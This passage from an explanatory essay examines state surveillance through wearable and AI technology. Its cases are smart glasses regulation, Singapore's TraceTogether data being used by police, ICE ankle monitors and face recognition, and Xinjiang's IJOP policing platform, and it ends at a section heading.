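BNN Bloomberg's *From smart glasses to AI pins* (2026) describes companies trying pins, pendants and voice recorders that clip magnetically to a phone, partly to avoid the hostility that Meta's cameras have met. Friend sells a pendant that listens to the wearer's conversations. Amazon sells Echo Frames, glasses with a voice assistant, and in 2025 it bought Bee, the maker of the wristband that summarises conversations. According to media reports in September 2026, Meta was expected to introduce glasses without a camera. In 2025 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, bought a hardware company co-founded by the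 former Apple designer Jony Ive to develop its own devices.

People wear most of these products, so a pendant can pick up conversations at the office, at the doctor's and in other people's homes, while a smart speaker such as Amazon's Echo stays in its owner's home. Leaving out the camera would reassure people who fear secret filming, but it would do less to hinder a state interested in what people say, because a voice assistant needs a microphone.

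The Looki L1, which went on sale in August 2025, comes closer to the freedom tag. It is a wearable camera for lifelogging, or keeping a continuous record of one's own life. It automatically records a short clip whenever it detects a meaningful change in the wearer's activity or surroundings, and AI turns the clips into a summary of the day. The owner can later search this archive by asking questions in ordinary language.

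In *Black Mirror?*, Ma, Govers and colleagues (2026) studied how people reacted to the Looki on TikTok, Xiaohongshu, Instagram and YouTube. They collected 5,053 comments (2,711 in English and 2,342 in Chinese) from August to December 2025, leaving out posts from the company's own accounts. Software grouped the comments by topic, separately for each language. The researchers then read a sample from every group and worked out the themes by hand.

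Commenters in both languages mentioned *Black Mirror* and *1984*, worried about bystanders being filmed, and saw possible benefits for people with dementia. The two groups differed over who might misuse the recordings. English-language commenters focused on personal relationships, where a recording could be used against a partner or colleague who denied having said something. They also feared hackers and distrusted large technology companies.

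The Chinese-language comments focused more on employers and governments. Some people called the device "a gift to capitalists" and expected managers to use it to squeeze more work out of staff. Others imagined permanent records on every citizen, or "an upgraded social credit system", a reference to Chinese schemes that rate or blacklist people and companies for their conduct. Many described AI surveillance as inevitable.

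The study cannot show how common these views are because it covers one product, people who comment on gadget videos don't represent the public, and the researchers describe group sizes with words such as "some" and "many". They attribute the difference between commenters in different languages partly to culture, including a greater acceptance of hierarchy. Experience could also explain it, since people who have lived with state surveillance know it firsthand. Resignation would also make it easier to get people to wear these devices, because those who think surveillance is inevitable may see little point in refusing one.

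### Restrictions in 2026

No country had banned smart glasses outright by August 2026, according to TechRadar's *Could Meta Ray-Bans be banned in Europe?*. Most of the firm restrictions apply to particular places. Moon (2026) reported in *New York is the first US state to ban smart glasses* that New York banned the glasses from all 1,240 of its state and local courts in July. Several British venues, including the pub chain Wetherspoon, have restricted them. In September Hamburg's state parliament adopted a motion calling for the glasses to be banned on the city's public transport and in its swimming pools. The head of the city's data protection authority had already said a complete ban could be possible, according to Carey (2026) in *Meta Glasses Face Growing Privacy Scrutiny Across Europe*.

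On 19 November the Dutch authority advised consumers not to buy AI camera glasses for general use for now and urged venue owners to ban them. A week later Dutch campaign and consumer groups asked an Amsterdam court to halt sales of Meta's glasses and to stop Meta training AI on recordings of people in the Netherlands. Soares reports that the court should rule by 24 December. In Germany a federation of consumer organisations has sued Ray-Ban, arguing that the company failed to tell buyers that using the glasses in public can break privacy law.

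The main EU-wide document so far is the *Statement on Smart glasses* (2026) from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national privacy regulators. The statement, dated 13 October, is not binding. It explains how the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, divides responsibility. A wearer who films a birthday party and shows the video only to family falls under a "household exemption", so the GDPR does not apply to them. The exemption ends if the wearer posts the video publicly or uses the glasses for work or politics.

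The exemption never covers the companies. If Meta AI analyses a picture with strangers in it to answer a wearer's question, the AI's provider must itself comply with the GDPR and cannot leave it to the wearer to inform the strangers. The EDPB also wants recording to be obvious, through bright lights, sounds or notifications to nearby phones.

Meanwhile, EU governments are backing changes that could make it easier to train AI on such footage. Their proposal would recognise AI training as a possible "legitimate interest", a legal ground that does not require consent. It would also drop the unconditional right to object that the European Commission had proposed. Even a strong right to object would help only people who knew someone had filmed them.

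American states have mostly produced bills and investigations. A Pennsylvania bill would require all smart glasses to show a visible signal while recording, according to Bradley's *New Law Would Require A Recording Light On All Smart Glasses* (2026). California's legislature passed a bill to penalise people who secretly recorded others with smart glasses in places generally considered private, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, as LAist's *Newsom vetoes measure that would have penalized the use of smart glasses* (2026) reported. He considered its language too broad, according to Holt's *Newsom vetoes smart glasses privacy bill* (2026). Texas's attorney general has been investigating since May whether Meta's glasses record people or collect biometric data, such as faceprints, without proper notice or consent.

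### The case against special rules for glasses

Ambrose (2026), in *How Existing Laws Can Address Surveillance Fears About Smart Glasses*, argues that most of these new rules are premature. Ambrose writes for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), an American think tank that generally opposes technology-specific regulation. All 50 states already have laws on recording conversations, and New York's courts forbid filming with phones as well as with glasses. Someone with bad intentions could livestream from a phone all day without a warning light. People once raised similar fears about phone cameras, and before that about cameras themselves.

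Ambrose also argues that bans would hurt people who benefit from the glasses. Blind people use them to identify objects and avoid hazards, and travellers use them to translate conversations. Ambrose would prefer a general federal privacy law and narrow measures against the black market in accessories that hide the light without disabling the camera. The United States already bans devices that jam GPS signals, and many states ban covers that hide number plates from toll cameras.

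The comparison with phones is weakest on secrecy, because someone filming with a phone usually has to hold it up, and the person in front of it can object or walk away. Laws against secret recording work mainly after the event, and only if the victim finds out. That is a good reason to require a reliable signal on glasses, and Ambrose already assumes the need for one in proposing measures against light-blocking accessories.

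Ambrose has a stronger case on state surveillance. A ban on glasses would still let the state collect much the same information from phones, watches and pendants. A general law limiting what companies may keep, and for how long, would restrict the state's access to data from all these devices, including the year of voice recordings that Meta now stores by default.

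## Singapore's tracing tokens and US ankle monitors

People can choose whether to buy Meta's glasses. Residents of Singapore had less choice about TraceTogether, a system for tracing people exposed to COVID-19, because the government eventually required it for entry to shops and workplaces. Many immigrants in the United States have no choice, because immigration officers make an ankle monitor or a phone app a condition of staying out of detention. In both cases the state decides who carries the tracker, though neither system listens to everyday conversation or needs much AI.

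### How TraceTogether worked

Singapore launched TraceTogether as a phone app in March 2020 and later gave out free tokens, small battery-powered devices that people could hang from a lanyard or keep in a bag. Both used Bluetooth, a short-range radio signal, to broadcast a code that changed regularly. They also stored the codes they received from nearby devices, along with the time and signal strength. A strong signal that lasted several minutes suggested two people had been close together. If one of them tested positive, contact tracers collected that person's log, and the health ministry converted the codes back into phone numbers.

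Vivian Balakrishnan, the minister in charge, told Parliament that the system collected only this proximity data and no GPS location or record of movements, according to the Singaporean news site Mothership (2021). Devices deleted their encrypted logs after 25 days, and the logs stayed with their owners until officials asked for them. Malay Mail (2021) reports that people had to hand over the token or enter a personal identification number to submit their data.

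Police could have used these logs to learn whom a person had met, but not to trace the person's movements through the day without other data. Singapore also ran SafeEntry, which recorded when people checked in at particular places.

By January 2021 about 78% of residents had the app or a token. From 17 May 2021 the government required one or the other for SafeEntry check-ins at places such as shopping centres, restaurants, workplaces and schools. People could leave the token at home, but without it or the app they could not enter most of the places they needed to go.

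### A promise meets the criminal code

In June 2020 Balakrishnan wrote on Facebook that only authorised contact tracers would use the data, and only to find infected people. Several other ministers gave similar assurances, according to the opposition MP Lim (2021). Then an MP asked whether the police could use the data for criminal investigations. On 4 January 2021 Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs (2021) replied that they could, because the Criminal Procedure Code let them obtain any data for that purpose.

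That power is very broad. Asia Law Network's *Why is everyone suddenly buzzing about TraceTogether?* explains that an officer can order someone to produce computer data that the officer considers "necessary or desirable" for an investigation. TraceTogether's privacy statement changed on the day the ministry replied.

Balakrishnan told Parliament the next day that he had not thought of the code when he gave his assurance, Mothership (2021) reported. He added that phone and banking records were not exempt from the code either. On 8 January the government acknowledged its error and promised a law in a statement, Singapore's Ministry of Digital Development and Information's *Upcoming Legislative Provisions For Usage Of Data From Digital Contact Tracing Solutions* (2021). Officials also disclosed that the data had already been used in a criminal investigation, according to Thomson Reuters Foundation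 (2021).

This was function creep, and it required no new technology or legislation. The police already had the power to demand data, and that power applied to TraceTogether's records as soon as they existed. Balakrishnan's explanation may well be true, but that would make the episode more worrying in one respect, because it would mean a government can break a privacy promise without anyone planning to. In *TraceTogether and police investigations*, Giam (2021), an opposition MP, objected that people might stop using the system, which would hinder the pandemic response. The entry rule, which took effect four months later, made it difficult to protest in this way.

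### What the new law allowed

Singapore's government introduced the *COVID-19 (Temporary Measures) (Amendment) Bill* (Parliament of Singapore, 2021) on 1 February as an urgent measure, and Parliament passed it the next day. It covered TraceTogether, SafeEntry and BluePass, a similar system for workers in dormitories and industries such as construction. The bill limited police use of the data to seven categories of serious crime and set penalties for unauthorised use (Mothership, 2021). BusinessLIVE's *Singapore bill supports using contact tracing data in criminal cases* (2021) lists murder, terrorism, kidnapping and serious sexual offences among them, and Thomson Reuters Foundation also lists drug trafficking.

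The law narrowed police powers, since the police could previously have sought the data for any offence. It also made criminal investigation a second purpose of a health system for as long as that system ran. Singapore has the death penalty for murder and some drug trafficking, so data from a tracing token could have helped prove a case that ended in an execution. A court would have had to convict the person first, a very different process from the one that put the mechanic on a list.

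Singapore lifted TraceTogether's check-in requirement for most places in April 2022, shut the system down in February 2023 and said it had deleted the data. The one exception was data from a May 2020 murder case, which the police kept.

### What the American devices report

Since 2004, US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) has run Alternatives to Detention, an electronic monitoring programme that requires people to wear or use a tracking device or app. Most participants are waiting for an immigration court to decide whether the government may deport them, and some have already received a final order to leave. A contractor, BI Incorporated, supplies the equipment and most of the staff who deal with participants.

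GAO's *Alternatives to Detention* (2022), a report by Congress's audit office, says the ankle monitor continuously tracks its wearer's location using GPS, Wi-Fi and mobile phone networks, and can alert the contractor if someone tampers with it. The monitor has a speaker for recorded instructions, but ICE's *Tech and Privacy Questions* says it cannot record sound. A wrist-worn device also tracks location and has face matching and messaging.

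SmartLINK, the phone app, collects much less. At a scheduled check-in, the participant takes a selfie, which the software compares with photographs from enrolment, and the app may record a single GPS position. ICE decides how often each person must check in. Other participants report by telephone, monthly according to GAO, and software compares their voice with a stored voiceprint.

ICE says SmartLINK cannot track people continuously on their own phones. The phones that BI issues can do so, but ICE has chosen not to use the feature. Hankinson (2025) testified to Congress that about half of participants used a contractor's phone, and Kohno and Roesner (2026) put the number of SmartLINK users in March 2025 at around 160,000. If the same share applied to those users, ICE could have begun tracking some 80,000 people around the clock without giving anyone a new device.

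When someone misses a check-in, the system automatically alerts a case specialist or an officer, and ICE's *What are Alternatives to Detention?* says staff deal with these alerts daily. In fewer than 1% of check-ins, the software finds that a selfie may not match, and a BI employee or ICE officer looks at the pictures before anyone acts. At a rate of 1%, 100,000 people checking in once a week would produce 1,000 such alerts a week, few enough for people to examine properly. Case specialists report violations to ICE, which can impose stricter supervision and has wide discretion to detain people whose cases are pending.

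The contractor must keep everything it collects, including voiceprints, for the life of its contract. TraceTogether's devices kept their logs for 25 days.

### From the app to the ankle

The programme peaked near the end of 2022, when ICE was monitoring about 375,000 people at once, according to Kocher's *Trump Administration Orders Massive Expansion of GPS Ankle Monitors for Immigrants*. Most of the growth before then came from the app. Documented (2025) reported that the total had fallen to 182,617 by 9 August 2025. It has changed little since, but ICE has moved people from the app to the ankle monitor.

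On 9 June 2025 ICE told its staff to put ankle monitors on everyone in the programme "whenever possible", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *ICE moves to shackle some 180,000 immigrants with GPS ankle monitors* (2025). According to a lawsuit against the policy, cited in Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE expands use of ankle monitors for immigrants*, officers may no longer release people under the usual supervision orders without some form of tracking technology, and pregnant women are to wear the wrist device.

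This took effect quickly, according to ICE's figures. In the first count of Donald Trump's second administration, 20,012 people wore ankle monitors. On 11 July 2026, the number was 53,192, according to *Over 50,000 People Are on ICE Ankle Monitors* (Kocher, 2026). In an earlier 2026 count, 46,302 of the 180,701 people in the programme, about 26%, wore ankle monitors. In September 2024, fewer than 10% wore any kind of device on the body.

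In late July 2026, the Department of Homeland Security, ICE's parent department, wrote to hundreds of Haitians in Ohio whose temporary protection from deportation was ending. It told them to bring their immigration documents to an office in Cincinnati, and many left wearing ankle monitors.

In June 2026 two legal organisations brought a class action to strike down the policy for everyone. They argue that ICE must assess each person individually and that it now tracks even people it has already judged to be neither dangerous nor likely to flee. The plaintiffs describe pain, bleeding, lost sleep and lost jobs, according to a statement by one of the organisations, Amica Center for Immigrant Rights (2026). In an earlier case, a federal court ordered ICE on 10 November 2025 to end all surveillance of one person, known as N.N., after finding that the agency had denied them due process, RFK Human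 Rights reports.

The department told Scripps News, in *The big and growing business of ICE ankle monitors*, that ankle monitors let officers track people more accurately than the app. A lawyer for the plaintiffs says the real reason is profit for BI's parent company, GEO Group, which is also the largest private operator of ICE detention centres. GEO does benefit, since its chairman told investors that the app is "far less expensive" than the monitors, and BI won a contract in September 2025 with an initial value of $1.02 billion. But GEO's gain is poor evidence of the government's motive, and the department's explanation is also plausible, because continuous tracking locates people better than occasional selfies.

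ICE and its critics also disagree about what monitoring replaces. ICE presents it as a way for people to stay in their communities at a fraction of the cost of detention. In a 2021 report described by Common Dreams (2021), two campaign groups, Mijente and Just Futures Law, argued that ICE often enrolled asylum seekers whom it would previously have released with no duty to report. For those people, monitoring would be a new burden rather than a less restrictive substitute for detention. The 2025 policy strengthens the campaigners' case, because most of the people it moved to ankle monitors were already living outside detention.

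### Does monitoring change behaviour?

The strongest evidence comes from criminal courts. Some judges order monitoring much more readily than others, so where courts assign cases to judges almost at random, researchers can compare similar offenders who received different treatment. In *Can Electronic Monitoring Reduce Reoffending?*, Williams and Weatherburn (2022) did this for non-violent offenders in New South Wales, Australia, and found that monitoring cut the share who reoffended within 24 months by 16 percentage points compared with prison. Di Tella and Schargrodsky (2013) used a similar design in Argentina in *Criminal Recidivism after Prison and Electronic Monitoring* and estimated a reduction of 11 to 16 points.

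These effects are large, but they are relative to prison. If prison makes people more likely to reoffend, because they lose their jobs or meet other criminals there, then some of the improvement comes from avoiding prison rather than from the tracker. A state that wanted to monitor its whole population would need to know how monitored people differ from people who are neither monitored nor imprisoned.

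*Release, Detain, or Surveil?* (Rivera, 2023) comes closer to that question. It studied defendants awaiting trial in Cook County, Illinois, again using differences between judges. Compared with ordinary release, monitoring reduced missed court dates and new cases for minor crimes. But it increased new cases for breaking the conditions of release, since monitored people have more rules to break and are more likely to be caught. Rivera found it unclear whether monitoring prevented enough serious crime to justify using it instead of release.

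The evidence is much weaker for immigrants. ICE says its programme raises attendance at court hearings, while the plaintiffs' lawyers say round-the-clock tracking has no effect on it. For the 2023 fiscal year up to February, ICE reported that the compliance rate was 94.9% and that 4.3% of people had absconded, meaning they left their address and could not be found. ICE calculated the 4.3% by dividing 24,380 absconders by 569,056 people, including 290,938 who were still enrolled and might yet abscond. Among the 278,118 who had left the programme, the share was 8.8%. GAO found that from 2015 to 2020 about a quarter of those who left had absconded.

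None of these figures measures the effect of the devices, because there is no comparable group without them. Participants can also leave the programme successfully without attending every hearing. ICE says that about 90% of participants left because it closed their case, reduced their supervision or used its discretion, and most of them were still in removal proceedings. Comparing one device with another would not isolate the effect either, because officers have traditionally chosen the device partly based on a person's criminal record and past compliance.

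The results for offenders may not carry over to a whole population. An offender on a monitor knows the rules, knows that an officer is watching and may go to prison for a violation. Most people would never commit a serious crime, so tracking them could prevent little serious crime. It might still change what they say, whom they visit and whether they attend a protest, and studies that count new arrests cannot detect this.

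### How much of the chain existed

Singapore came close to having every resident carry a tracing device, though people could leave a token in a drawer between trips. ICE's programme covers only about one US resident in 1,900, but an ankle monitor stays on at home and in bed. Singapore's officials had to collect a log from each person whose contacts they wanted, while ICE can look up an ankle monitor's movements at any time. To follow everyone, a state would need both Singapore's coverage and ICE's constant access.

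TraceTogether matched codes, and ICE's software compares faces and voices to confirm who is checking in. Neither system interprets what a person is doing, so people make the decisions, which takes a lot of time. ICE's contractor has roughly one case specialist for every 125 participants. At that ratio, a country of 50 million people would need 400,000 of them. ICE puts the programme's daily cost at just under $4.20 per person, or about $1,530 a year, roughly eleven times the $140 that Bostrom imagined for the freedom tag. ICE's figure dates from when most participants used the cheaper app. AI that could do the case specialists' work would remove much of this expense, so the current programme's cost is a poor guide to what mass monitoring will cost later.

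Enforcement in both countries depends on officers and courts. Singapore could use tracing data to prosecute someone, and ICE can detain or deport a person it tracks, but neither device can injure its wearer on command. An ankle monitor cannot hold anyone in place either. If a wearer cuts it off, ICE receives an alert and a last known position, but someone still has to find them.

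## Xinjiang's policing platform

ICE's ankle monitors report a person's location, and officers interpret it. In Xinjiang, a region in far western China, the police use a computer system, the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP), for part of that interpretation. It combines records about residents, flags people whose behaviour the authorities consider abnormal, and sends officers to investigate. The authorities have put some of those people in detention camps.

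About 13 million Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims live in Xinjiang. The Chinese government launched a "Strike Hard" campaign against terrorism there in 2014 and intensified it after Chen Quanguo became the region's Communist Party chief in August 2016. Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019) cites credible estimates that the "political education" camps held up to a million people, or about one in 13 of the region's Turkic Muslims.

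Much of what outsiders know about the platform comes from the same report. In early 2018 Human Rights Watch, an international campaign organisation, obtained a copy of the phone app that officers use to communicate with the IJOP, and Cure53, a security company in Berlin, reverse-engineered it. The version dated from November 2017. The researchers reconstructed much of what the app told officers to do, but without a password they could not examine the central system that chose the cases.

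### Where the data came from

In March 2016 a state-owned military contractor, China Electronics Technology Group Corporation, announced that it would build a system to predict terrorism by collecting information about people's everyday behaviour and flagging unusual activity. According to Human Rights Watch, the system's sources included street cameras, some with face recognition or night vision, and "wifi sniffers", which record the unique addresses of nearby phones and computers. It also drew on visitor logs from housing compounds and schools, and records of electricity use and parcel deliveries. Petrol stations read number plates and made drivers swipe an identity card, so the police could tell when someone filled up a car registered to another person. The system linked all this to each resident's national identity number.

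Some checkpoints had gates called "data doors". People walking through knew that the checkpoint was reading their identity card or face, but not that the gate was also collecting identifying numbers from their phones.

Officials gathered the rest in person. From 2014 the authorities sent 200,000 officials to visit and watch households, and a later campaign required officials to stay regularly in Muslim families' homes. The app had fields for a person's height, blood type, political affiliation, bank account and relatives. Visitors could learn things that the sensors missed, such as whether someone avoided the neighbours. The data sources that Human Rights Watch identified do not include microphones recording everyday conversation. AI wearables could add such recordings and make many home visits unnecessary.

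### What the police treated as suspicious

The app listed 36 "person types" for special attention. One type, people who knew how to make explosives, had an obvious connection with violence. Others covered people who seldom used their front door, collected money for a mosque "with enthusiasm", or failed to take part in activities organised by the Communist Party. The app also listed 51 suspicious internet tools, including WhatsApp, Telegram, Skype and many virtual private networks (VPNs), which can hide what a person does online.

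Officers had to question some people only because a relative had a new phone number or had been abroad for more than 30 days. Rules like these multiply the number of suspects. If 1,000 people were flagged and each had 20 relatives who had not yet been flagged, officers could have 20,000 more people to question.

Most of the criteria could apply to any ethnic group, and Human Rights Watch concluded that the platform collects data on everyone in Xinjiang. But the detentions fell disproportionately on Uyghurs. Human Rights Watch (2020) analysed the Aksu List, a leaked spreadsheet of more than 2,000 people whom the authorities detained in one part of Aksu prefecture between mid-2016 and late 2018, and is confident that everyone on it is Uyghur. Uyghurs make up 80% of the area's residents, so a process that ignored ethnicity would have detained about 400 people from other groups.

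Criteria such as studying the Quran without permission would explain part of that gap. Ethnicity may also have counted directly. *Hardwired Repression* (2026), a report by the Washington research organisation C4ADS, lists signs of ethnic identity among the surveillance triggers used in the region.

### From an alert to a camp

An electricity alert illustrates the usual sequence. The platform detects unusual consumption and sends an officer the dates and meter readings. The officer investigates and picks an explanation from a menu that includes renovation, new appliances, farming, and tools with no reasonable domestic use. The officer then records whether the police should investigate further, and why. Before sending anyone to a camp, officials considered the person's "general performance" and other information.

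Police could act faster at a checkpoint, where the platform matched people by identity card, face or phone. The app's code contained three instructions for officers: collect information, hold the person for interrogation, or arrest them immediately.

Other people stayed out of the camps but could no longer move around freely. A man whom Human Rights Watch calls Alim was released after several weeks in a police detention centre. A week later, an alarm went off as he entered a shopping mall. Police took him to a station and advised him to avoid public places. He objected that he had gone everywhere without trouble the week before, and an officer replied that they updated the list every day. After another alarm went off at a checkpoint, he stayed at home for weeks.

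Officials recorded a reason for detaining each person on the Aksu List, usually in a sentence or two. The platform had flagged one woman, Ms. T, for "links to sensitive countries" because she had received four calls from a foreign number in March 2017. Her entry listed the length of the calls to the second. When Human Rights Watch called the number, her sister answered. Another entry concerned a man who had studied the Quran in the mid-1980s and later let his wife wear a veil.

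Officials cited terrorism or extremism for about 10% of the detentions, but did not accuse any of these people of committing, plotting or supporting violence. About four in five of them were on the list because of a relative. If the process was meant to find terrorists, almost all its results were false positives. It makes more sense as a way to lock up anyone whose loyalty was in doubt, and official documents instructed that people "who ought to be taken, should be taken".

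China's constitution requires prosecutors or courts to approve arrests. Human Rights Watch found no sign that either was involved in these detentions. Police and other officials made the decisions alone, and the detainees had no lawyer or trial.

### What officers did by hand

Much of the automation was simple. Under a typical rule, an officer was supposed to investigate if a car's driver was not its registered owner. Apart from face recognition, the parts of the system that Human Rights Watch could examine needed little AI, and officers had to find out for themselves why a phone had gone silent or a family had used more electricity. Human Rights Watch could not establish whether the central system used anything more advanced.

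An official who helped run the platform told Human Rights Watch in 2019 that local arrest quotas had led officers to detain people at random, including drunkards and people who argued with their neighbours, and to call them extremists. Later, officers had more checks than they could finish, so they asked leading questions. If the platform had lost track of a villager, they suggested that he had been working in his fields, and once he agreed, they recorded that everything was fine.

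Human review was part of this system from the start, but this official said that officers confirmed cases without good reason while the quotas applied, and cleared people without checking when the officers were exhausted. One person's account is not enough to establish how common either practice was, but officers across the region had reasons to behave this way. The app scored them on completing tasks, and open refusal was dangerous because the campaign also detained officials considered disloyal.

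The official was unsure whether colleagues faked the checks out of conscience or tiredness. Either way, some residents escaped detention because people did the checks. A language model that telephoned residents and compared their answers with location records would not get tired, although nobody has reported such a system in Xinjiang.

### Switching off the phone

Police in Xinjiang treated a missing phone signal as a reason to investigate, so they did not need to fit people with ankle trackers. When the platform lost track of a phone, it sent an officer to find out why. One of the 36 person types covered people who had stopped using a smartphone or gone back to a basic handset. The Aksu List shows that officials detained people for going "off grid", for example by "switching off their phone repeatedly".

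Leaving the phone at home would have given little protection. Checkpoints also read identity cards and faces, and the platform sent alerts about cards and vehicles that disappeared from its records. Using someone else's phone account was also risky. One woman bought a SIM card with her son's identity card and used it to call her daughter, who was studying abroad. The daughter told Human Rights Watch that the authorities detained her mother and brother two days after the purchase.

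Police stopped people in the street or at petrol stations and searched their phones by plugging them into a scanner. One man's wife said that officers found WhatsApp on his phone and asked for a receipt after he explained that it came installed on new phones in the country where he lived. She sent him one, but the authorities took him to a camp soon afterwards. Others said they did not know which apps or files were forbidden, so they could not be sure they had removed them.

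A few people found ways around the checks. In Xinjiang in the summer of 2019, Vera Zhou, a student at the University of Washington, would pretend to have forgotten her identity card when she left her own police precinct. She acted like a wealthy student from the Han majority who could not be bothered with mall security. One day she forgot to pretend and scanned her card, and an alarm sounded, according to ChinaFile's *‘Because There Were Cameras, I Didn’t Ask Any Questions’* (2020). Her trick depended on guards waving through a confident woman who seemed to be Han, so it would not work against a camera that could identify her without the card.

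Singapore's residents could leave a tracing token in a drawer between trips without being questioned. A state that applied Xinjiang's rule to AI wearables would treat it as evidence against someone if their glasses stopped transmitting.

### The government's explanation

Chinese officials say they are fighting "three forces" in Xinjiang: separatism, terrorism and extremism. The region has suffered serious violence, including riots in 2009 and a market bombing in 2014, both in its capital, Urumqi. In a March 2019 white paper, the government said it had arrested nearly 13,000 terrorists since 2014. Officials claim their technology targets criminals "with precision". According to Oudtshoorn Courant (2020), China describes the camps as vocational training centres. It still gives "social stability" as the reason for its policies in the region.

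The attacks were real, but outsiders cannot easily check how many there were or who was behind them, because the government controls the information. The claim of precision is much harder to defend. Even if all 13,000 were terrorists, a million detainees would mean about 77 for each terrorist. The Aksu List, which comes from officials' own records, also contradicts the claim, because most of the reasons it gives for detention are lawful acts. Relatives abroad recognised 18 of the names, and two outside experts judged the list authentic.

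### The system in 2025 and 2026

By 2018 and 2019, as well as finding suspects, officials were using the platform's data to screen applicants for police jobs and anti-poverty programmes, check people buying second-hand cars, and choose "politically reliable" workers for transfer to factories elsewhere in China. According to a January 2020 procurement document, the company that built the platform also won a contract worth nearly $43 million for a similar one in Yinchuan, the capital of Ningxia, where many Hui Muslims live.

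Human Rights Watch (2026) reported in August that mass surveillance and arbitrary detention continue in Xinjiang. Some camps appear to have closed, but official figures indicate that hundreds of thousands of Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims remain in prison.

The police are also still buying equipment. *Monitoring the Frontier* (Kondi, 2026), a C4ADS study of Xinjiang, Tibet, Inner Mongolia and Hong Kong, found that police bureaus are the main buyers of surveillance technology in all four and are acquiring AI systems that recognise people by their bodies. The study draws on more than 300,000 procurement records, according to *How China surveils the "Five Poisons"* (Tatlow and Feng, 2026). C4ADS's May report lists the IJOP among the platforms that process Xinjiang's data. C4ADS (2026) also describes a 2024 contract for a system that tracks students' movements, meals and curfew compliance in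 real time at a vocational school in Xinjiang.

Purchase records are good evidence of what the police want and can afford, but not of how many people the platform now flags or what happens to them. The rules that Human Rights Watch found in the 2017 app may also have changed since.

### Does surveillance reduce unrest?

It is difficult to measure whether any of this prevents protest, because police buy more equipment where they expect trouble. Heavily watched places could therefore have more unrest than others even if the equipment worked.

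Beraja, Kao and colleagues tried to get around this problem in *AI-tocracy* (2023). They took 9,267 episodes of unrest in China between 2014 and 2020 from GDELT, a database of events extracted from news reports. About a quarter were protests, and the rest were public demands or threats, such as threats to boycott. They also searched almost three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019 and found 28,023 in which police and other security bodies bought from face recognition companies.

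The researchers first tested whether unrest leads police to buy face recognition. When unrest in a prefecture, an administrative area below a province, rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much it usually varies), police purchases rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. To check that unrest was the cause, the researchers predicted local unrest from 18 weather measures, combined with whether unrest was happening elsewhere in China on the same day. Thunder or heavy rain can affect whether people gather, but should have little direct effect on what software the police buy. Predicted unrest was followed by a larger rise in purchases, of 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations.

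They then tested whether the technology works by asking whether weather that favours unrest has less effect where the police already own more AI. In simplified form, the model is:

unrest = *a* × AI + *b* × weather + *c* × (AI × weather)

Here AI is the amount of AI the police had bought by the previous quarter, and weather is the amount of unrest predicted from the weather. The full model also controls for lasting differences between prefectures, nationwide changes over time and local economic conditions. If AI suppresses unrest, *c* should be negative. In the first version of the estimate, *b* was 0.92 and *c* was −0.23, so favourable weather had about a quarter less effect on unrest in a prefecture with one standard deviation more police AI than average. Where police had bought both AI and high-resolution cameras, the effect was reduced by more than half.

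The estimate is imprecise. With every control included, *b* was 0.95 and *c* was −0.27 (standard error 0.125). The 95% confidence interval for *c* runs from about −0.51 to −0.02, so if *b* is treated as exact, the true reduction could be from 2% to 54%.

In one of several checks, Beraja and colleagues found that AI bought by public bodies outside the security services, such as hospitals and schools, had no clear effect on unrest. This makes it less likely that the result just reflects better-run local governments. But the AI purchases, unlike the weather, were not close to random. A police force that bought face recognition might have recruited more informers at the same time, and the study could not measure every such change.

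However, the same study found that cameras alone did not reduce unrest. This suggests that recording more people achieves little unless someone or something can interpret the images, which would make interpretation the most important step.

The study cannot settle what happened in Xinjiang. Its main analysis excludes contracts signed by provincial governments, which account for almost 40% of the police AI contracts there. It also measures purchases of face recognition, while the IJOP combined many kinds of data with home visits and mass detention. If protest is rare where the state has locked up as many as one in 13 of a population, the camps may explain that better than the software does.

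The results also do not show total control. They compare places with somewhat more or less AI, and a reduction of a quarter leaves most of the effect in place. The researchers do not think China owes its political stability mainly to AI. Their other findings are more relevant to whether such control could last. Police forces that bought the technology hired fewer officers a year later, and a larger share of the new recruits worked at desks. Companies that won contracts after local unrest produced about 49% more software within two years, including products for ordinary businesses. Repression therefore helped to fund better tools, which needed fewer people to operate.

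Some people protest anyway. In August 2025, an activist who had already left China remotely operated a projector in a Chongqing hotel room to display a call for democracy on a nearby tower, according to Human Rights Watch's *World Report 2026: China* (2026). Police could not arrest the activist immediately, however quickly they identified who was responsible. But leaving China does not put activists entirely beyond the authorities' reach. Uyghurs who returned to Xinjiang for visits told Human Rights Watch that the authorities had pressed them for information about activists abroad.

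## Face recognition by US immigration agents, and the European ban

In Xinjiang, the police recognise faces at checkpoints and through street cameras. US immigration officers can do it wherever they are, using a phone app called Mobile Fortify. The people they scan do not have to wear or carry anything, so the state does not need the wearing link. The Department of Homeland Security also wants to develop face recognition glasses, in which case the officer would wear the AI device. The European Union has banned most live face recognition by police in public places, although the ban has large gaps.

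### What an officer learns from a scan

ICE and Customs and Border Protection (CBP) have used the phone app Mobile Fortify since June 2025. An officer points the phone at someone's face, or photographs their fingerprints, and the app searches government databases for a match. According to 404 Media's *ICE Is Using a New Facial Recognition App to Identify People*, which drew on leaked ICE emails, the face recognition comes from a CBP system that ordinarily photographs travellers entering or leaving the country. Mobile Fortify extended that system from border checks to use on the street, an example of function creep.

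The app searches one of the department's own databases, which holds more than 270 million biometric records (Gioino, 2026, *DHS wants to build AI smart glasses using the facial recognition tech*). It also searches visa and passport photographs, an FBI crime database and state driving licence records. Many of the people in these collections are citizens who only applied for a driving licence or passport.

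The officer gets results almost at once. They include the person's name, date of birth, nationality and immigration file number, according to user manuals described in 404 Media's *Inside ICE’s Supercharged Facial Recognition App of 200 Million Images*. The app can also show whether an immigration judge has decided that the person should leave the country, so one scan can identify someone and give the officer a reason to arrest them.

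Illinois and Chicago sued the department in January 2026 over its surveillance in the city. According to their lawsuit, officers had used the Mobile Fortify app more than 100,000 times since its launch, or nearly 500 times a day. The department classed the app as "high-risk" in its inventory of AI systems. Gioino reports that officers began using it before the department completed the privacy assessments the law requires.

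Fast identification can help the person being scanned. A citizen who has left their papers at home might be released after a minute instead of spending hours in custody. But this helps only if the match is right, or if officers accept other evidence when it is wrong.

### Two wrong names for one woman

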